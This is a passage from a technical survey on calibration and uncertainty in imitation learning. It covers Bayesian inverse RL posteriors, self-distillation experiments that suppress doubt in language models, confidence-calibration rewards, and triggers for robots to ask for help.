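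In the log with 70% summaries and 30% translations, slips and hidden goals would look the same. If the translations are all slips, a system should summarize more than 70% of the time, but if they reflect different goals, it has good reason to ask which output is wanted. An engineer who can consult the assistant could tell which is true by asking about the same document several times. The answers would vary if the translations were random slips and stay the same if they reflected a colleague's goal.

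### Checking a posterior over rewards

The simulations described so far test what a system infers from its own actions. Bayesian IRL excludes those actions from the calculation, but its posterior over reward functions may still be too narrow, either because the program approximates it badly or because the demonstrator doesn't behave as the designer assumed. Bajgar and colleagues tested the approximation in 100 random grids of 64 squares, each square with its own reward. In each grid, a simulated expert gave five demonstrations of five steps, following the Boltzmann-rational formula with $\beta=2$.

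They compared three programs. ValueWalk samples from the posterior by a slow but nearly exact method, so they used it as the reference. QVIRL is their own faster method, and AVRIL is an earlier fast method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021. For every square, each program gave a range that should contain the true reward with 90% probability. The last column shows how well a policy based on the average of each program's posterior performed, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible.

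| Method | True reward inside 90% range | Expert's action probability inside 90% range | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −22 |

AVRIL's ranges missed the true reward almost half the time, and the resulting policy was worse than random. The cause lies in how it represents the demonstrator's plans. The reward for an action and the values of actions are linked by

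$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where $Q^*$ is again the value of an action followed by the best possible behaviour, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. AVRIL learns a spread of possible rewards but only a single estimate of $Q^*$, and it penalises rewards that don't fit this estimate. The demonstrations are really consistent with many different $Q^*$ functions, each with its own best policy. Tying all the rewards to one of them removes most of that uncertainty.

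If the penalty is too weak, the posterior drifts back to the prior, and if it is too strong, the posterior shrinks towards a single guess. Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL the penalty strength that worked best on ten extra grids, so careless tuning doesn't explain its poor result.

QVIRL instead learns a distribution over $Q^*$, including how the values of different actions vary together. The formula then converts this into a distribution over rewards in one step. The original Bayesian IRL method converted rewards into $Q^*$, which requires working out the best behaviour again for every candidate reward. ValueWalk also avoids this, but is still slow because sampling from the posterior takes a lot of computation.

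QVIRL's posterior differed from the reference despite its coverage of 90.1%. Its predictions of the expert's choices differed from ValueWalk's by a total variation distance of 0.21, not much less than AVRIL's 0.25. It was also less accurate about unlikely but bad possibilities. The researchers had each program choose a policy that did as well as possible in the worst tenth of cases under its own posterior, and then scored these policies using ValueWalk's samples. In the worst tenth of cases, ValueWalk's cautious policy scored 62 and QVIRL's scored 50. A system deciding whether a question is worth asking depends on this part of the posterior, because an improbable mistake may do the most harm.

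The same grids show why an expert's behavior can be wrong for an imitator that knows less. Five demonstrations of five steps reach at most 25 of the 64 squares. The best policy under the true rewards scores 100 on them by definition. Across the rewards that the demonstrations don't rule out, it averages 64, and it scores −4 in the worst tenth of cases, because it crosses squares that the demonstrations never reached. An expert who knows the rewards can cross those squares safely, but a system that has seen only the demonstrations has good reason to avoid them.

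For two Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues had no near-exact posterior to compare with, so they checked how well each method predicted an expert's actions in new games. In Pong, QVIRL gave those actions a log-probability of −2.1, while cloning gave them −14.8. The two methods scored almost the same number of points. Cloning therefore copied the expert's skill, but its predictions were much too confident, which game scores alone would not have revealed.

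All these experts were programs that obeyed the Boltzmann-rational formula, and in the grids the inference used the correct value of $\beta$. When the true rewards come from the assumed prior and the behaviour comes from the assumed model, an exact posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated on average, so a 90% range contains the truth 90% of the time, whatever the model is. The comparison with ValueWalk therefore tests the approximation, not the formula. Even an exact posterior can be wrong about a person, whose choices don't come from the assumed model.

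### A demonstrator who is still learning

Researchers can also deliberately build a mismatch into a simulation. Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same, but a person in unfamiliar surroundings gets better with practice. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated what happens if the observer ignores this learning.

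The simulated world was a grid of 25 squares with a hole and two rewarding squares. Each rewarding square was worth a whole number of points from 0 to 4, which gives 25 possible reward functions, and the observer initially gave each a probability of 4%. The demonstrator knew nothing about the grid at first and learned by trial and error. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that assumed the demonstrator was experienced gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4%. An observer that mistook an experienced demonstrator for a learner did about as badly.

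This figure could come from an observer that is still undecided or from one that is confident in the wrong reward function. The second is more likely, because 181 demonstrations contain many choices and the Bayesian formula counts each one as further evidence.

A roughly correct model of how the demonstrator learns was enough to avoid most of the harm from ignoring learning. Giles and Chan varied a parameter that sets whether the demonstrator learns mainly from immediate results or from the outcome of the whole attempt. When the true value was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches were as harmful as ignoring learning.

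The observer that ignored learning did worst on the earliest demonstrations and improved as the demonstrator's behaviour became more stable. Giles and Chan take this as support for letting people practise before researchers start recording. But an observer that models learning correctly may lose information if it discards the early attempts. Suppose a machine has two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. An experienced user who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so the user's choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets a banana and presses the same button again probably likes bananas. In some of the larger simulations, learners also revealed more about their goals than experienced demonstrators did.

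### Choosing what to ask the demonstrator

A system can also use its posterior to decide what to find out next. In active IRL, the system chooses a starting situation and the demonstrator shows what to do from there. This is the closest the system comes to asking a question in these simulations, although the demonstrator answers by demonstrating rather than by stating the goal.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a plausible rule for choosing which demonstrations to request can fail completely. The rule, proposed by Kweon and colleagues, requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One of the test grids has a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally useless, so the expert picks at random and remains unpredictable however much the system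 learns. The rule can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever because it doesn't separate randomness in the expert's choices from the system's uncertainty about the expert's goals.

Their alternative is to ask where the answer should reveal most about whether the system's own policy is wrong:

$$\alpha(s_0)=I(\tau;E\mid s_0,D)$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations so far, $\tau$ is a possible new demonstration starting from situation $s_0$, and $I$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about $E$ from seeing $\tau$. For every situation and every alternative action, $E$ records whether the system's choice is at least as good, worse by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, or worse by at least that much. A loss of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step adds up to $\varepsilon$ over infinitely many steps, because later losses count for less.

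Under this rule, the system doesn't ask about the jail, because no action there can be worse than another. It also stops asking about a pair of actions once it has determined which is better, even if it hasn't determined by how much. Bajgar and colleagues provide a separate rule for learning the reward function itself, under which the system would continue asking.

They prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations the system needs before its policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with an expert who makes mistakes. Earlier guarantees assumed a perfect expert, so the system could learn the best action in each situation by seeing the expert act there once. The new rules also performed better than earlier ones in their experiments in small grids.

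A system with an overconfident posterior may not benefit from any rule for choosing demonstrations. In the tests of QVIRL, each program could request up to 30 demonstrations, chosen by the rule for learning the reward function. QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten demonstrations. In a moon lander simulation, where ValueWalk is too slow to use, QVIRL did much better with chosen starting points than with random ones.

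The guarantee's probability comes from the posterior, and the proof assumes that the system knows $\beta$ and how actions affect the world. If the system assumes too high a $\beta$, it will stop asking too soon. In the example with eleven choices, a system that assumed $\beta=5$ and could stop at 95% confidence would stop with a 27% chance of having the wrong goal. In a simulation, researchers can measure the size of this error because they set both the true and the assumed $\beta$. Giles and Chan used simulated demonstrators because they had no access to any real person's true reward function or learning process.

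## Training experiments on language models

Researchers can't list everything a language model knows, as they can for a simulated demonstrator, but they can create a gap in knowledge by giving two copies of one model different information. In self-distillation, one copy, the teacher, receives privileged information, usually a worked solution. The other copy, the student, sees only the problem and learns to match the teacher. The method needs no larger model, and it often raises scores while shortening answers.

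### Doubt with and without the solution

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how the solution changes the way a model writes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, and picked 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model then answered these problems with different amounts of help. They counted how often its answers used ten words that usually signal uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table shows these counts divided by answer length.

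| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

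With the full solution, uncertainty words fell by 95%. Most of that came from answers a seventh as long, but the words also became only a third as frequent. Kim and colleagues describe the help by how much it reduces uncertainty about the right answer:

$$I(y^*;c\mid x)=H(y^*\mid x)-H(y^*\mid x,c)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $c$ is the extra information, $y^*$ is an ideal answer and $H$ measures uncertainty. A model that can read the solution has little to doubt, so its confident manner is appropriate. The question is what happens to a copy that learns the manner without the solution.

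### Learning from answers written with help

The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and another on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view. They then tested both versions on new problems without help. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions for school students, and MATH500 is a broader set of competition problems.

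| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| After 800 unguided answers | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| After 800 solution-guided answers | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so wrong examples can't explain the collapse. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation research, warn that AIME has only 30 questions a year and that one model's score can vary by up to 15 points between random seeds. The small changes after unguided training could well be noise, but training on the guided answers lowered scores by 25 to 35 points on all four tests.

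The guided answers were also about 2,000 tokens long, compared with 12,000 for the others. The model may therefore have learned to stop working early as well as to stop expressing doubt, and this experiment can't separate the two.

Self-distillation often trains the student on its own answers. The student writes an answer, and the teacher, which can see the solution, assigns probabilities to the next token at each step. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like DAgger, this corrects the student in situations that its own choices produced, but the corrections still come from a teacher that has more information than the student.

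Robert and Qader explain the effect on doubt with a formula from work by Shen and colleagues. The signal for a token $v$, after the partial answer $h$, is

$$\log\frac{p(v\mid x,c,h)}{p(v\mid x,h)}$$

The training signal is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. If the student would write "wait" 10% of the time and the informed teacher would write it 1% of the time, the signal is ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ −2.3. Training therefore discourages the student from pausing, even though it may need to pause where the teacher doesn't.

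Kim and colleagues compared a method of this kind, SDPO, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and makes the ones that score better more likely. Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved slightly on AIME 2024, from 54.7 to 56.0, and used slightly more uncertainty words. Under SDPO, its score fell by about 40% when the teacher was shown the full solution. The drop was smaller when the teacher was shown only the final write-up, but the model still scored lower than it had before training.

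The same comparison on Qwen3-8B shows that a model can also express too much doubt. With the model's long reasoning switched on, both methods reduced the number of uncertainty words. GRPO cut fewer and left performance on new problems roughly stable, while SDPO cut more and made performance worse. Updating the teacher along with the student lowered performance further, because the teacher became more confident as the student did, and then trained the student to be even more confident.

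### Penalising the words themselves

To test whether losing these words causes the harm, Kim and colleagues added a penalty to GRPO. GRPO gives each token an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if training should make the token more likely. For the ten uncertainty words they replaced it with

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,-0.5)$$

so that training always discouraged those words, even in a correct answer. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under SDPO. The researchers suggest that the model may still have expressed doubt in words that weren't on the list.

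This is better causal evidence than the fine-tuning results, because it involves neither the teacher nor the solution. But it doesn't separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of what follows, since a model that can't write "wait" or "check" may also do less checking.

A companion study adds expressions of doubt instead of removing them. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts by two Qwen3 models without reasoning training. They cut each attempt short and let the model continue, sometimes after inserting a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" The inserted sentence gave no hint of what was wrong, but it led to a correct answer in about 15% of the failed attempts. When they cut the attempts 90% of the way through, almost none recovered without the sentence.

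The researchers inserted doubt only into failed attempts, so the doubt was always justified. In ordinary use, when four reasoning models expressed doubt about a step with no visible error, they were on a wrong path in only 16% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. These expressions are therefore poor indicators of error, but they can still be worth making because a false alarm only wastes some tokens, while a missed error leads to a wrong answer. The researchers also found that 800 training examples were enough to instil or suppress the habit of expressing doubt.

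### Why the same method helps in chemistry

SDPO had earlier beaten GRPO on a set of chemistry questions while producing much shorter answers with fewer uncertainty words. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the chemistry and mathematics results to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six kinds, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same kinds. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests use different problems.

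They checked this within mathematics by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems. With up to 128, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO. SDPO's early success didn't carry over to new problems, where it did the most harm when the training set was smallest.

A likely reason is that a student who has practised hundreds of molecular-weight calculations can work out the answer without the solution the teacher had, so the teacher's confidence suits the student too. On an unfamiliar problem, the student still sounds confident but doesn't know how to solve it. Training scores alone wouldn't reveal this fault.

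### Confidence stated as a number

Uncertainty words are only an indirect measure of confidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, had models end each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". They trained two models with SDPO and a related method, SDFT. The table gives the average stated confidence and, in brackets, how many percentage points higher it was than accuracy.

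| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7% (58.7) | 97.2% (48.1) | 93.5% (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (32.4) | 99.6% (32.0) | 97.3% (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83.1% (49.3) | 88.2% (43.0) | 94.9% (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (36.7) | 98.1% (30.5) | 98.5% (30.5) |

In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, confidence rose after self-distillation, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed. The models were badly overconfident beforehand and remained so, but these results don't support the paper's conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse.

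In one case, Qwen3-8B on tool use, SDFT made stated confidence worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because the model rated almost every answer as nearly certain. For Olmo on the same task, that chance rose from 35% to 50%.

Their theoretical argument holds up better. A statement of confidence is something the student copies, like any other action. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of solving problem $x$, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also has the privileged information $z$. If that information helps on average, then

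$$\mathbb E_z\big[\mu_T(x,z)\mid x\big]>\mu(x)$$

The DeepSeek model in the first experiment solved 98% of problems when given the solution and 30% without it. An honest teacher with the solution would claim 98% confidence, but a student that copied this claim without having the solution would be right 30% of the time.

In the proposed fix, the teacher still supplies the reasoning, but the confidence figure in the training data is replaced with the student's measured success rate. The student attempts each training problem several times, and a program checks the answers. Eight attempts per problem were enough. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, average confidence under SDFT fell from 99.6% to 69.9%, while accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.6%, leaving confidence 0.7 points below accuracy. The fix overcorrected on science questions, where confidence ended 11.8 points too low, and Olmo remained overconfident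 by 8 to 23 points.

In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao hoped for a training penalty that would be small for changes that fix calibration and large for any other change. Replacing only the confidence figure comes close to that, although it relies on a program that can check the answers.

### A student that stops looking

A student can lack information about an image that it could recover by taking an extra step. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about small details in large images. The teacher sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part, while the student sees the whole image and can zoom in with a tool. The relevant part typically fills 68% of the teacher's view and 1.1% of the student's. The enlargement alone raised the untrained model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%.

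The teacher never needs to zoom. The original model zoomed on every question, but after ordinary distillation it zoomed on only 48.3%. Students that other teams had trained and released zoomed on between 7.1% and 58.7%. Four of these students also answered "yes" to false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model, and they abstained far less when the researchers covered up the evidence.

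The released students lost accuracy when they decided for themselves whether to zoom, although they could still find the right place when forced to zoom. In one of Dai and colleagues' own training runs, the student's inclination to zoom was worse than chance at predicting which questions it would get wrong. Zooming less isn't a fault in itself, since a model that zooms on every question isn't selective either.

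They separate two sources of error. Let $T$ be the teacher's probabilities for an answer, $\bar T$ their average over all the cases that look the same to the student, and $p$ the student's own probabilities. Then

$$\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,\bar T)+\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar T\,\|\,p)$$

Better copying shrinks only the second term. The first depends on what the student can observe, so it shrinks only if the student gets better information.

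Their method therefore trains the decision to zoom separately from the answer. The student first answers without zooming, and training makes zooming more likely on the questions it tends to get wrong. A second signal rewards it for zooming in on the region that the teacher saw. The resulting model kept 87% of its zoom calls. It scored 5.5 points higher on average than ordinary distillation when both had 4 billion parameters, and 3.5 points higher when both had 9 billion.

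### Choosing what the teacher sees

Robert and Qader argue that a teacher can safely use privileged information if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use. A hint about the next step may meet this condition, but a final answer does not. In one comparison they describe, a stronger model taught a weaker one. The student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when it had the final answer and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. In another, the teacher saw a critique that rewrote only the student's wrong steps. Teaching with this critique scored 5.3 points higher than teaching with the reference solution.

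Other repairs keep the solution but follow the informed teacher less closely. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, shows why this may be necessary with a student that justified its answer by appealing to a "reference solution" it had never seen. His method uses one teacher that sees the first half of the solution and another that sees all of it. The student's target $q$ is

$$\log q=\log q_{\text{half}}+\lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}}-\log q_{\text{half}})-C$$

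where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda=0$ the student copies the half-informed teacher, and with $\lambda=1$ the fully informed one. Intermediate values pass on part of the extra knowledge. The method reduced shortcuts of this kind by 21.7% and raised the average score by 2.3 points over copying the fully informed teacher.

Another method in the review shows a model the answer without the problem to find which tokens the answer alone makes likely, then removes that part of the signal. With this method, the student's use of uncertainty words stays stable. Robert and Qader caution that almost all this work is in preprints less than six months old, mostly on one family of small models. No study has yet compared all the kinds of privileged information under the same conditions.

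Their review also bears on measuring a clone's uncertainty by sampling it repeatedly. In one study, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had lost some rare but correct solutions. An engineer who treated agreement among its samples as a sign of knowledge would trust it too much on those problems.

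### Hidden answers and hidden goals

In all these experiments, the hidden information is an answer or a detail of an image, not what a user wants. The first step of the argument also applies when a user's goal is hidden, because an assistant who knows what each colleague wants shows a student as little hesitation as a teacher who has the solution.

A student model that lacks the solution to a mathematics problem can often find it by thinking longer, so losing its doubt lowers its scores. But if it doesn't know whether a colleague wants a summary or a translation, thinking longer doesn't help, and it needs to ask or find evidence in past requests. Penalising uncertainty words might then hardly change how often it picks the right document, yet still remove the hesitation that could have led it to ask.

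The zoom experiment is the closest parallel, because the student has an action that would supply the missing information and learns to use it less. But that information is in the image, so the student can get it without asking anyone. Some of the repairs also carry over better than others. By Robert and Qader's test, an unrecorded goal is the worst thing to show a teacher, since the student can't reconstruct it. And a program can check a sum repeatedly, but only the colleague can tell the student whether "the usual" meant a summary.

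### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gao pointed to hallucination in GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a sign that cloning already caused unjustified confidence, but he didn't test the connection. In 2023, Schulman argued more specifically that fine-tuning a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it to produce baseless answers.

Two studies in 2024 supported the imitation argument. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others and hallucinated more as it learned them. Katie Kang and colleagues found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the responses its training data gave for unfamiliar examples. Changing those responses to "I don't know" could therefore teach the model to answer unfamiliar questions that way. This fits the imitation argument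 well, because what the model does when it lacks a fact depends on what the demonstrator did in the same position.

Later work treats unfamiliar facts as one of several causes. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that tests also contribute, because tests that give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess. Rewriting the training answers, as in *Stick to What You Know*, doesn't change that incentive.

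Answers can also be unsuitable even if they contain no unknown facts. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when they used the solutions supplied with the problems, but rose to 94.6% when they used correct solutions that the model had written itself. The supplied solutions differ greatly in style from the model's own reasoning, and accuracy may have fallen because they leave out steps the model needs. They would then be like the demonstrator who does mental arithmetic and never uses the calculator.

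### Does reward restore calibration?

Gao expected reinforcement learning to correct a clone's confidence, since an agent that is consistently too confident or too cautious earns less reward. He added that a badly designed reward can cause new problems, and that a clone further trained with some reinforcement learning might have the faults of either method, both or neither. Xie and colleagues appear to find the opposite. They argue that likelihood training, as used in cloning, naturally produces calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning makes models overconfident.

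Qwen3-4B was trained on the same seven kinds of task in three ways: fine-tuning, GRPO, and DPO, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last column gives the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

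| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In this experiment, GRPO slightly lowered the calibration error, which Xie and colleagues attribute to better accuracy. The results show that fine-tuning can correct the model's confidence and that further GRPO mostly doesn't. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, they don't show what effect that earlier training had.

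This study measures confidence from the model's output probabilities, not from a figure the model writes in its answer. For multiple-choice tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label. For the other tasks, the researchers ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Measuring confidence this way makes it possible to work out what effect each kind of training should have.

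Suppose an answer is correct with probability $q$, and the model says "Yes" with probability $p$. Likelihood training maximises

$$q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which peaks at $p=q$. GRPO, as Xie and colleagues used it, gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

Because this is a straight line in $p$, the best choice is $p=1$ when $q$ is above one-half and $p=0$ when $q$ is below it. A model that is 60% likely to be right should therefore always say "Yes".

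The trained model did almost exactly this on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In one group of answers, 44% were correct and the average probability of "Yes" was 1%. In the next group, 67% were correct and the average probability was 96%. The first probability is far too low as a statement of belief and the second is far too high, so "overconfidence" describes only the second. The same probabilities are nearly ideal for giving yes-or-no verdicts when both kinds of error are equally bad.

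Gao measures what a system does, which a reward can improve. Xie and colleagues measure whether the system's probabilities match frequencies, and a reward for the single best action does nothing to preserve that match. In an office where 70% of colleagues want a summary, a well-rewarded system would ask with probability 1, but that wouldn't mean it was certain what a given colleague wanted.

The fine-tuning results are also compatible with the argument against cloning. The training data included the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong, so the model learned about its own reliability rather than copying the confidence of a better-informed source. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for Gao's view. In their runs, GRPO added uncertainty words when a model used few and removed some when it used too many, without the losses that came from copying an informed teacher.

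### When reasoning settles the answer first

Token probabilities are even less informative about a model that reasons before it answers. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice and content-moderation tasks. On commonsense questions, the largest model had a calibration error of 16.8 percentage points before training, 14.8 after GRPO and 6.0 after fine-tuning. The GRPO models were more accurate than the fine-tuned ones, by about 3% on average.

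They found that the final token mostly repeats a conclusion the reasoning has already reached, so its probability is close to 1 whether the conclusion is right or wrong. GRPO can't correct this by favouring better-calibrated attempts, because the model hardly ever produces any. The process resembles Gao's two-step description of a clone. Any remaining uncertainty comes from which line of reasoning the model happened to take.

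The comparison between the two methods is uneven because the fine-tuned models learned to give the answer directly, whereas the GRPO models reasoned first. Some of the difference in calibration may come from the reasoning rather than the reward. To improve calibration, Yaldiz and colleagues added a term that adjusts the probability of the final token. This lowered the calibration error by up to 9 points at about the same accuracy.

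Calibrated probabilities are useful because a separate rule can act on them. Xie and colleagues had a program look up documents whenever the model's confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a look-up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the model's confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the program looked up documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the improvement it would have gained by doing so for every question.

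### Paying for honest confidence

A reward can also directly favour more or less confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* traced overconfident statements to the reward models used in training on human feedback, which gave higher scores to confident answers regardless of their quality. Gao warned about this kind of faulty reward.

*Rewarding Doubt* has the model state its confidence $c$ in its answer and rewards it with $\log c$ if the answer is right and $\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong. The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of −0.61 if it states 70%, and −1.39 if it states 99%.

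Such rules have a direct connection with conduct. Suppose a user relies on an answer only if the stated confidence $c$ is above some threshold $t$. Relying on a right answer gains $1-t$, relying on a wrong one loses $t$, and ignoring the answer gains nothing. Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain is

$$\int_0^c (r-t)\,dt=rc-\frac{c^2}{2}=\frac{r^2-(c-r)^2}{2}$$

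Rewarding a model for one decision at fixed stakes trains it only to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Averaging that reward over all possible stakes trains it to state the probability itself. The averaged reward is a penalty on squared error, known as the Brier score, plus a term that the stated confidence can't affect. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its rewards this way, from an assumed distribution of risk thresholds.

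These rewards may reduce accuracy somewhat. Zhang and colleagues compared GRPO with RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward, on two models and two tasks. RLCR had a lower calibration error in all four tests, for example 0.175 instead of 0.304 for Qwen3-8B on tool use, but its accuracy was 4 to 9 percentage points lower. Zhang and colleagues developed a competing method, though RLCR also had a lower calibration error than that method in one of the tests. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, try to improve correctness and confidence together by also rewarding the model partway through its reasoning.

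The same scoring rules would work for a belief about a person's goal. A system could state a 70% probability that a colleague wants a summary, and a rule would score that probability once the colleague said what they wanted. Developers would have to collect these answers from people, since no answer key contains them.

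## Tests of whether systems ask when they do not know what a person wants

Robots that learn by imitation often ask for help by handing control to a person. The person does part of the task, and those actions become new training data. The robot needs a trigger for handing over control, but most triggers in use can't detect when the robot doesn't know what the person wants.

### Error, disagreement and risk

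SafeDAgger, which Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho published in 2016, trains a second network on the expert's labels to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If the network predicts that it would, the expert takes over.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several copies of the imitator and treat the variance of their actions as a measure of doubt. *CubeDAgger* (2025) writes the method as two conditions that must both hold before the robot may act:

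$$|a-a^{\pi}|\le\bar\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a^{\pi}-a^{\pi_k})^2}\le\bar\sigma$$

Here $a$ is the expert's action, $a^{\pi_k}$ is the action that copy $k$ proposes, $a^{\pi}$ is the average of the actions proposed by all $K$ copies, and the designer sets the limits $\bar\Delta$ and $\bar\sigma$. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) combines the novelty of a situation with the risk of failing the task, and sets its thresholds to limit how much of the person's attention it uses.

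Disagreement among copies of a model shows that they lack training data, but it doesn't show when the recordings leave out what a person wants. Suppose people sometimes want a cup in the left bin and sometimes in the right one, and the recordings don't show who wanted which. After enough recordings, copies that predict the average movement will all agree on steering between the bins. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the same copies would disagree, and the robot would be right to stop.

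Comparing the robot's action with the expert's detects a wrong guess about the goal, because the expert knows the goal. But it requires the expert to supply an action at every step. Once trained, an error predictor such as SafeDAgger's could work without these actions, since it can learn that the robot is often wrong after a message like "the usual, please". It would still need a suitable threshold, because in the office where 70% of colleagues want a summary, a predictor that outputs only the more likely verdict would classify every summary as safe.

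*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticises fixed thresholds for a different reason, that they adapt poorly as the robot improves. Its robot instead learns when to request help. In the paper's driving example, a car in front suddenly turns right, which is a hazard rather than a doubt about anyone's goal.

### A threshold with a guarantee

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a robot that distinguishes between not knowing what the person wants and not being able to do it. An imitation-trained policy proposes ten courses of action. A learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a language model describes the results in words. A second model, the verifier, then assigns each description a probability of being the one that fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option.

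The verifier's probabilities are unreliable, so the researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Each of $N$ examples gets a score of 1 minus the lowest probability that the verifier gave to any correct option. For a target error rate $\epsilon$, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil(N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, called $\hat q$. With 80 examples and an error rate of 15%, $\hat q$ is the 69th smallest score. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. In new situations of the same kind, the kept options then include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time.

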